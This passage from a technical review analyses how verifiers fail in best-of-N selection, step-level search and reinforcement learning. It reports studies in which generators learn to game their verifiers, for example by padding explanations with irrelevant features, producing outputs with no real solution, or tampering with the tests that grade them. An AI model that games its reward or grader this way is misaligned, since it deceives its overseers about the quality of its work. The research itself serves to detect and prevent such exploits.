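Here *d*² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the responses from the generator's usual output. It is 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

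The decline rules out the most harmless explanation, that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If that were so, the winner's true quality would keep rising with its score, only more slowly than the score suggested. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must be of some other kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for a true decline, so the term would apply to verifier C in the table but not to A, whose accuracy only levels off.

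Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This doesn't conflict with the proof that extrapolation can fail, because the proof allows for any possible verifier, while these reward models were closely related and were tested on the same kinds of prompts they had trained on. A developer who uses a verifier on new kinds of problems has less reason to expect a formula chosen at small *n* to hold at larger *n*.

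### Choosing at every step

A verifier can also choose between partial solutions. In step-level beam search with eight paths, the generator writes 64 candidate first steps, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the eight with the highest scores. The generator then writes eight continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates again. This repeats until the paths reach a final answer.

The search cannot return to a path that the verifier has dropped. Suppose the verifier has a 97% chance at each step of keeping at least one path that can still succeed, and these chances are independent. The chance that such a path remains is then 74% after ten steps and 40% after thirty.

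*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this kind of search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. One verifier was an outcome-supervised value model, which learns from final answers to estimate the chance that a partial solution will reach the correct answer. The other was a process reward model trained on Wang and colleagues' step labels.

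The metric was coverage, so a search succeeded if any of its final paths had the right answer. Because the verifier didn't have to choose a final answer, any loss came from its choices during the search.

Search did better than plain sampling when each produced a single solution, but its lead shrank as the number of solutions grew, and sampling eventually overtook it. On MATH, sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The comparison also favors search, which generated 256 candidates at every step to produce those 32 solutions.

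To test the effect of distribution shift, Yu and colleagues left one of MATH's five difficulty levels out of training and tested on it. The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with search minus its coverage with plain sampling, in percentage points.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 4 | Level 4, held out | Level 5 | Level 5, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
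| Value model, 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

With 32 candidate solutions, the value model's deficit grew by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 points on Level 5. The Level 4 loss is notable because the training data included both easier and harder problems from the same competitions.

The PRM's deficit grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The test set has 500 problems across all five levels, so changes this small could be noise. They also aren't good evidence that the PRM is more robust to shift, since it was already around 40 points behind on familiar levels. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing step labels partly explain its poor performance.

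The experiment doesn't isolate the verifier, because Yu and colleagues also excluded the held-out level from the generator's training data. A generator that has never trained on Level 5 problems probably writes fewer promising first steps, which makes selection harder even if the verifier judges them as accurately as before. Withholding the level from the verifier alone would separate the two effects.

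### Good paths that the verifier drops

Yu and colleagues examined why searches failed when a value model chose which eight of 64 partial solutions, or paths, to keep. They counted a path as valid if the generator could complete it to the right answer in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches, the value model dropped every valid path at some step, usually one where few of the candidates were valid. In the rest, the generator produced no valid path at some step.

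The 77 to 89% figure probably overstates the share of failures caused by the verifier. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, the generator has 1,024 chances at every step to reach the right answer to a MATH problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, at least one path will count as valid 64% of the time, and a good verifier might well discard that path.

Still, Yu and colleagues kept valid paths more often by drawing paths at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature), instead of always taking the eight highest scores. With a temperature of 10, the share of selections that kept a valid path rose 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each of the held-out levels. On GSM8K, the gain was 1.6 points.

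At that temperature, the selection is almost random. The scores estimate probabilities, so they range from 0 to 1, and a path with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0. Random selection may have worked better because the highest-scoring paths were similar and shared the same mistake, although Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

Their other remedy was to complete each partial solution once and have the same verifier score the result. It worked best when they ignored the partial solution's own score altogether, with gains of 1.7 points on MATH, 6.0 on held-out Level 4 and 2.5 on held-out Level 5. They measured both remedies on individual selections rather than whole searches, so it isn't clear how much either would raise final coverage. They also didn't try larger verifiers or more training data.

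Another possible repair is to let the search go back and change earlier steps. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which the generator writes a string of zeros and ones, and ones are better. The verifier's scores lag one step behind, so both possible next digits get the same score, and guided generation is no better than flipping a coin. One step later, the score shows whether the previous digit was good, but an ordinary step-by-step method can no longer change it.

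One algorithm sometimes erases its latest step, with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores. For a broad class of verifier errors, the resulting damage provably doesn't grow with the length of the solution. In experiments on balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python programs, the algorithm matched the intended distribution of outputs better than simpler methods did. These tasks are much simpler than olympiad proofs, and the method still needs a reasonably accurate verifier.

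### Generative verifiers in 2026

Recent results suggest that generative verifiers can choose well from small sets. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to read several solutions together and pick the best. On both mathematics and code, the trained model chose more accurately than majority voting and than the same model with prompting alone. Each training example had 2 to 16 solutions, at least one of them correct, so it is unclear how the model would handle hundreds of solutions, where rare errors matter most, or a set with no correct solution.

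Collecting more verdicts on each solution helps on some problems and not on others. Iyengar tested this on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, accepting each one based on either a single verdict or the majority of nine, and then submitting a random accepted solution. Each verdict came from a judge picked at random from eight language models. With 64 solutions per problem, using nine verdicts instead of one added 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It added nothing on MATH-500, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

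Iyengar also chose the solution with the highest combined score from an ensemble of verifiers. This was 86 to 93% accurate on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was about 43% accurate, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge's verdict. A selection method that works very well in mathematics can therefore be a poor choice in another subject. The ensemble and the judges are different verifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss on GPQA came from taking the top score.

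Selecting code with model-written unit tests leaves a similar shortfall. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports results for 500 candidate programs per task, using CodeT, a selection method that looks for agreement between the programs and the tests. The table compares CodeT with the best possible choice from the test results, and with coverage.

| Benchmark | CodeT | Best possible choice from the test results | Coverage |
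|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On BigCodeBench, a better selection rule could recover at most 7 points. Recovering another 18.6 points would require better tests, because correct and wrong programs often behave identically on the current ones.

Sometimes it is better not to use a verifier to select an answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that, in tests on questions about videos, selection by a verifier didn't help, and sometimes did significant harm, when majority voting already came close to the best result possible from the candidates. In other cases, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself, which also took less computation because it didn't have to read the candidates. Selection was worth the computation only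 when voting left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family.

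## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the verifier?

When a verifier picks a bad solution in best-of-N, the mistake affects only that answer. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's judgments are used to train the generator, so accepting a bad solution leads the generator to produce more similar ones.

Each RLVR update reinforces an accepted wrong solution as much as a correct one. Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them. It also accepts another 5% that contain a kind of error it always misses, and rejects the remaining 65%. For simplicity, assume each round of training doubles the probability of every accepted solution relative to every rejected one, though real updates are smaller and less uniform.

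| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 93% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 87% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 62% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 13.5% | 5.5% | 29% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 1% |

The generator improves greatly with training. The verifier doesn't change, but its true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions it rejects, falls from 93% to 1%. At first it rejects most wrong solutions because most contain errors it can recognise. Training teaches the generator to avoid those errors, so the wrong solutions that remain are mostly ones the verifier misses. A developer who tested the verifier only before training would have used solutions that the generator no longer writes.

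In this example, six out of seven accepted solutions are correct throughout. In real training that share can rise or fall, and if it falls far enough, the generator gets worse at its task.

### How errors slow learning

The usual measure of how much a verifier can teach a generator is Youden's index,

J = TPR + TNR − 1.

If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, correct solutions receive an average reward of TPR and wrong ones 1 − TNR, a difference of J. Training compares each solution with the average of its group, so only this difference pushes the generator toward correct solutions. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts everything or accepts at random. If J is negative, wrong solutions receive more reward on average than correct ones.

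Zhou and colleagues measured a TNR of 0.68 on a weak generator and 0.17 on a strong one. Assuming a TPR of 0.9, J is 0.58 for the weak generator and 0.07 for the strong one. If learning speed is proportional to J, a generator learns about eight times more slowly at 0.07 than at 0.58. The common training algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which offsets some of this slowdown. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, the slowdown is then about sixfold.

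The smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from random variation. Estimating it with the same relative precision takes about 50 times as many solutions.

These figures compare two generators, not one generator before and after training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a generator produces exploitable false positives as training proceeds. The TPR would probably rise above 0.9, since verifiers accepted nearly all correct solutions from strong generators. With a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.17, J would be 0.17.

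### Random errors

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it errs. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. The generator can't learn to trigger random errors because nothing else about the solution affects their probability.

Rad and colleagues predict from a theoretical analysis that random verifier errors slow learning if J is positive, stop it if J is zero and reverse it if J is negative. Results from experiments on code matched this prediction, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

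Some generators tolerate a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers the average J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. When the training budget is fixed, slower learning can therefore lower final performance.

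Improvement on a benchmark doesn't prove that the generator learned anything from the verifier. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm, test problems that were already in the model's training data, and the strength of the model.

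### Errors that the generator can learn

In the table above, the verifier initially accepts one in fourteen wrong solutions, all with the same kind of mistake. If it instead accepted one in fourteen at random, its initial TPR, TNR and J would be the same, but by the same arithmetic the generator would be right 99.6% of the time after ten rounds, compared with 85.6% in the table. The systematic error does more harm because it gives one kind of wrong solution the full reward every time, whereas random errors give every kind a small average reward.

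Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by adding false positives to a rule checker. Gupta and Joshi report that one error cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the generator already produced the feature that caused the error and how much extra reward the feature earned. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the generator didn't learn to exploit it.

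Systematic errors do less harm if the generator can't learn to exploit them. In one study, programming tests with gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2 points. Wrong answer keys do more harm. When researchers replaced all the reference answers with a model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points across five mathematics benchmarks.

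False negatives can also train a generator to write answers in a format that the checker recognises, which is usually harmless.

### More accurate on a fixed test, less reliable in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that improving a verifier's accuracy can make it less useful for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule checker compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model reviewed the answers that the rules rejected. This design recovers correct answers written in unusual notation, but it also rewards any wrong answer that the smaller model accepts.

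The table compares the same 1.5-billion-parameter verifier before and after it was fine-tuned to judge answers. Precision is the share of the verifier's acceptances that are right. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, among those the rules had rejected. The last column gives the generator's average accuracy over six benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run.

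| Check used in training | Reviewer's precision | Reviewer's TPR | Generator's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0% |
| Rules and original reviewer | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned reviewer | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned reviewer did better on both measures in the fixed test, but the generator learned to exploit it. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped while a separate judge, GPT-4o, found that correctness was falling. The generator had begun to produce outputs that contained no real solution, and its benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed. With the original reviewer, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgment.

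GPT-4o is also a learned verifier, though its judgments closely matched people's on 1,000 ordinary responses. That test is weaker evidence of how well it grades nonsense, but the collapse on benchmarks with known answers supports its judgment here.

The original verifier also accepted many adversarial inputs in a separate test, so it wasn't necessarily safe. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find the verifier's flaws during training. A stability result therefore applies to the particular verifier and generator that were trained together.

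A discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters did better. It had a precision of 90% and a TPR of 78% on the fixed test, and when the researchers used it in training, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. So high accuracy alone doesn't make a verifier exploitable. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the generator more opportunity to influence the verdict. But this verifier was also larger and had different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

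All these verifiers were given the correct answer. Verification without a reference answer probably allows more errors that a generator can learn to exploit.

### Rewarding the steps

A generative verifier can also work well in training. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs without human labels or answer keys in *ScalePRM*. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and its majority verdict on each step became that step's label. The PRM that worked best when used to train another model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept it fixed while using it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

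The generator averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from an answer key. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gain doesn't seem to be the side effect seen in other Qwen experiments. But the benchmarks are small. On each of the two AIME contests, which have 30 problems a year, the lead amounts to one problem.

A PRM that judged steps without explaining them scored higher on ProcessBench, 67.5 against 65.7, but the generator trained with it was weaker, averaging 44.1% accuracy. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the verifier that scored better on a fixed test wasn't the better training reward.

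The success depended on rules about the form of a solution. Without them, the generator learned to add unrelated material that caused the PRM to score the wrong content, and the generator's accuracy fell almost to zero. When rewards were based on individual steps, some formulas also let the generator raise its score by changing the number of steps without improving the reasoning.

The training problems for the PRM and the generator also came from the same collection, so the subject and difficulty were familiar. Other results with PRMs are worse. Gupta and Joshi report that when *VeriGate* used a PRM to reward whole solutions, the generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They also cite a study in which 43% of the reward gained by training against a PRM disappeared when researchers rephrased the solutions. The rephrasing was meant to keep the reasoning the same, so that part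 of the reward must have come from wording.

Even without an obvious exploit, a fixed PRM can become less accurate as the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi report an example from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), in which a PRM trained in advance lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. PRIME instead updates the PRM throughout training, using the generator's latest solutions and labels from an answer key, so the PRM can learn from errors that were rare or absent in its original training data.

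These updates directly address the shift in the generator, but they need correct labels, which a developer working on open-ended proofs may not have. Updating a PRM with its own verdicts risks reinforcing its mistakes.

### Measuring the damage exactly

Most studies of reward hacking judge success with a benchmark or another model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program could score explanations exactly.

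Each problem is a request to use a computer system, described by ten features such as the user's role and the target of the request. A list of rules determines whether the request is allowed or blocked. The generator must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of necessary features that the explanation cites.

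The researchers then weakened this verifier in seven ways. Before training, they measured how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this selection error equals (1 − J)/2, so a J of 0.58 corresponds to an error of 21%. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from separate runs.

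| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only for missing features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
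| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 30.8% | 0.641 |

The generator exploited the sufficiency check by citing irrelevant features, which the check didn't penalize. In one run, this verifier gave the final explanations 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The check for missing features failed in the same way. The decision-only check instead failed because almost every explanation already stated the right decision. All the solutions in a group therefore usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the generator no training signal.

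These results support the distinction between learnable and random errors but also complicate it. Misreading features at random should only slow learning, yet the generator ended up worse than it began at the two higher noise levels. The drops are 0.05 to 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop in one run could be due to chance, but all three runs showed one.

The result may occur because the noise isn't strictly random. The verifier misreads individual features, and when it misreads each one 15% of the time, it gets at least one of the ten wrong in 80% of explanations. The average noisy score can then rank explanations differently from the true score. Random errors in an accept-or-reject verdict preserve the ranking on average as long as J is positive. The result also depends on the optimizer. In an earlier version of the training code that didn't limit the size of updates,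 the same noise reduced the true score to 0.083.

Verifiers that gave wrong scores but mostly correct rankings did little harm. One lacked a rule that the real system used, but the generators trained against it still ended at 0.875 and 0.840. Training against a language-model judge led to a similar final score of 0.865.

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that selection error predicts the damage best when combined with the direction of the error. At the same selection error and number of useful updates, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. The researchers fitted this relationship after the runs, and its size differed in a second implementation.

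In ten further runs there, the generator trained on the sufficiency check always scored lower than the one trained on the exact score. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and three of the ten gaps were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The direction of the effect therefore looks more dependable than its size. The task is also narrow, and all the models had about 4 billion parameters.

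### Does training create exploitation or inherit it?

Researchers disagree about where exploitation comes from. Some think the generator already makes the errors that the verifier accepts, and training only preserves them. Others think training makes these errors much more common than they were among the original model's accepted solutions.

The first view has support from theory. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is

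π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two accepted solutions to the same problem have the same reward, so their relative frequency never changes. Training works as a filter, as in the first table, where correct solutions outnumbered accepted errors six to one throughout. The experiment on programming tests with gaps fits this view, because the amount of accepted wrong code didn't grow over 800 steps.

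Other experiments support the second view. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on coding problems in which a model could tamper with the test that graded it. Gupta and Joshi report that two of six models first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained such tampering, began exploiting the test within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to exploit the test, but their true performance only stalled. Prior exposure to tampering seems to have made the outcome worse, but models didn't need it to learn the exploit.

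In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that both views can be right, depending on how many problems share a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and calculated the exact probability of each of 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

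Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts the answer 37 on one problem and rejects it on the other 63 problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each rejection also makes 37 less likely on the problem where it earns a reward. If the verifier accepts 37 on every problem, there are no rejections to make it less likely.

Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16.0% and accuracy only 84.0%. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect, which is strong evidence that the shared parameters caused it.

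The rise to 16.0% is weak evidence of amplification by itself, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half ended below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Whether training amplifies a shared error therefore also depends on the learning rate.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each of which removed the same number of errors it accepted. One removed an error shared by every problem, and the other removed errors specific to single problems. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The two repairs would have scored the same on a fixed test that counts accepted errors.

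Li and colleagues' explanation fits the larger experiments. Gaps in programming tests usually differ from task to task, whereas tampering with the grader can work on every task. The empty outputs that fooled Huang and colleagues' reviewer may also have worked on many problems. But nobody has measured how widely those errors were shared across tasks, and Li and colleagues present their explanation only as a hypothesis.

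### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the change in accepted errors with calculus. Let *p* be the share of solutions that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, the generator's accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*). Reward rises while accuracy falls whenever

*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*, with d*p*/d*t* > 0.

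For example, suppose the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 81% while the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 20% to 22%. The reward has improved, but accuracy has fallen from 64.0% to 63.2%.

To see when *q* grows, let **g**, **h** and **n** be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct solutions, accepted errors and rejected solutions. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, *q* grows exactly when

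(**h** − **g**) · (**g** − **n**) + *q*‖**h** − **g**‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct solutions over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct solutions. When it is negative, learning to solve the problems helps suppress the errors. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce themselves, since the more common they are, the more they influence the next update.

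In simulations, the effect of training on accuracy depended on what share of accepted solutions were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and accuracy both improved. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These thresholds don't apply to language models in general.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to make exploitation easy. Before reinforcement learning, 30% of the model's training examples were wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and each prompt contained such an answer. The result shows how far reward and accuracy can diverge, but not how often they do so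 in practice.

The verifier's feedback can't reveal this kind of failure. Suppose that in one case every accepted solution is correct and in a second case half are wrong, but the verifier accepts the same solutions in both. The rewards, updates and training logs will be identical. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring method can distinguish the cases from that record alone. Distinguishing them requires other information about correctness, which can come from reading a few solutions or from a trusted answer key.

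In the digit task, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to change the updates. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. The result with partial checking is encouraging evidence, but the method's proof does not guarantee it, because the proof assumes that the checks cover all the accepted errors the generator produces.

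### Rare errors and hard problems

The dispute over whether training creates exploits or the model already had them is partly about what counts as new. A generator can only be rewarded for something it has written, so every exploit must have had some initial probability. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 solutions, a test with 1,000 solutions has only a 1% chance of including it. But Rahman and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems with 16 solutions each, so a single pass would produce nearly three examples on average. A behaviour that seems new after training may have been too rare for anyone to notice before.

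Hard problems can increase the share of accepted solutions that contain inherited errors, even if training only filters solutions. Suppose a generator solves one problem half the time, and the verifier rejects all its wrong solutions. The generator never solves a second, harder problem, but the verifier accepts 1% of its solutions anyway. Across both problems, about 2% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If training continues until the verifier accepts every solution to both, that share rises to 50%, even though the accepted solutions to the first problem are still all correct and those to the second are still all wrong.

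A rise in the overall share of accepted errors therefore does not by itself show that training has made the generator favour them. To avoid this confusion, Li and colleagues calculate the share for each problem separately and then average the results. To apply the same test to a large language model, researchers would need to sample enough solutions to each problem before training to find the rare accepted errors, and they would need a trusted way to recognise them.

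## What can theory guarantee about a verifier on new inputs?

Suppose a developer tests a verifier on 1,000 labelled solutions held out from training, and it misjudges 20. If those solutions are independent draws from the training distribution, the developer can be 95% confident that the verifier's true error rate on that distribution is below about 2.9%. This reasoning applies to any verifier, however large or opaque, because it depends only on how the solutions were sampled.

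The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the developer didn't use the test solutions to choose the verifier or its threshold. Ten solutions to one problem provide less evidence than ten solutions to different problems, because the verifier may misjudge all ten for the same reason. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the distribution that the test solutions came from. Extending it to new inputs requires an assumption about how they relate to the old ones.

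### Two elementary bounds

Let *B* be the set of problem–solution pairs that the verifier misjudges. If the verifier and the standard of correctness stay fixed, so does *B*, and a distribution shift only changes how often pairs in *B* occur. The verifier's error rate is *D*train(*B*) on the training distribution and *D*deploy(*B*) on the deployment distribution.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs:

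TV = max over *A* of |*D*deploy(*A*) − *D*train(*A*)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. Since *B* is one of the sets *A*,

new error ≤ old error + TV.

Another bound uses ratios. Suppose that no input becomes more than *C* times as likely, so *D*deploy(*x*, *y*) ≤ *C* · *D*train(*x*, *y*) for every pair. Adding this up over all the pairs in *B* gives

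new error ≤ *C* · old error.

The table applies both bounds to a verifier with an old error of 2%.

| Change in the inputs | TV | *C* | Distance bound | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the old inputs disappear and the rest become twice as common | 50% | 2 | 52% | 4% |
| Geometry rises from 2% of inputs to 20% | 18% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Geometry rises from 2% of inputs to 100% | 98% | 50 | 100% | 100% |
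| 5% of inputs are of a wholly new kind | 5% | None | 7% | No guarantee |

At *C* = 50, the ratio bound allows an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The distance bound is more useful when a few inputs are entirely new, while the ratio bound is more useful when all the inputs are familiar but come in different proportions.

Both bounds describe the worst case. In the second row, the verifier's error rises to 20% if it misjudges every geometry solution and nothing else, but stays at 2% if its errors are unrelated to the subject.

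A verifier won't necessarily fail when the bound guarantees nothing. The translated summaries that LeVine and colleagues tested share almost no text with the English originals, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1. The reward model still lost less than 7 points of accuracy.

### Selection and training

In best-of-N sampling, *C* is at most N, whatever rule picks the solution. This is because a solution can be returned only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance of generating it in a single attempt. If a verifier misjudges 2% of the generator's ordinary solutions, it misjudges at most 20% of those it selects at N = 10. At N = 50 the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

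This bound can be close to the true value. In the earlier example, 0.1% of samples are wrong solutions with the highest scores. At N = 100, one of these is selected 9.5% of the time, and the bound is 10%.

The bound guarantees an error below 1% at N = 100 only if the verifier's ordinary error is below 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the verifier to judge about 30,000 labelled solutions without a mistake. At the pace of Hard2Verify's annotators, labelling them would take about 75,000 hours.

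If the problems change as well, the factors multiply. If some problems become up to five times as common and the system uses best-of-10 selection, *C* can reach 5 × 10 = 50.

Reinforcement learning has a much weaker limit. In the previous section's idealised formula for training with a penalty of strength β, a reward between 0 and 1 can make a solution at most *e*^(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, so it may exceed even this limit.

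No finite *C* exists for inputs of a wholly new kind. If a PRM's training data contains only mathematics, any probability of a legal argument appearing later is infinitely larger than it was in training. *C* may technically be finite when a language model wrote the training solutions, because the model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but a *C* of a trillion is no more useful than an infinite one.

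### Measuring the distance between old and new inputs

Neither elementary bound is easy to apply, because the developer rarely knows TV or *C*. Two collections of long proofs will hardly ever contain the same text, even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing their texts reveals little about TV. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate the variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. They also consider it too strict, because it counts differences that would not affect any available classifier.

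Their alternative considers only the classifiers that a training method could produce. For verifiers, call this class *H*. For any verifier *h* in *H*,

new error(*h*) ≤ old error(*h*) + Δ + λ.

| Term | Meaning for a verifier | What a developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Old error | Share of old solutions that *h* misjudges | Labelled old solutions |
| Δ | Largest change, from old to new inputs, in how often two verifiers in *H* disagree | Unlabelled old and new solutions |
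| λ | Lowest sum of old and new error that any single verifier in *H* can reach | Labelled old and new solutions |

Suppose *h* has an old error of 2%. The pair of verifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between the two settings disagrees on 1% of old solutions and 31% of new ones, so Δ is 30%. If the best single verifier has a combined error of 3%, *h* has a new error of at most 35%.

The term λ represents the possibility that old and new inputs require incompatible verifiers. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), it is zero if both settings share a labelling rule and *H* contains that rule. A fixed standard of correctness provides the shared rule, but *H* may not contain it, since there may be no language model of a given size that can apply the standard perfectly to olympiad proofs. Nobody can check this without labelled proofs.

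For large language models, Δ is the bigger obstacle. If a model can learn to tell old solutions from new ones, *H* probably contains two verifiers that agree on all the old solutions and disagree on all the new ones. Δ is then close to 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing. For example, a model would easily learn to tell the short-answer solutions in ProcessBench from the proofs in Hard2Verify.

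Estimating Δ from samples also adds an error that grows with the VC dimension of *H*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension were one billion, reducing this error to 10 percentage points under Ben-David and colleagues' formula would take about 100 trillion unlabelled solutions from each distribution.

### Why some new labels are necessary

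*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no training method can avoid these problems in general by studying the unlabelled new solutions. Without labelled examples of the new kind, a fixed labelling rule and a small Δ don't guarantee success, and neither do a fixed rule and a small λ.

In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Every other point is an old input with the label 0, and the points between them are new inputs with the label 1. The only available classifiers split the line at one place, labeling everything on the left 1 and everything on the right 0.

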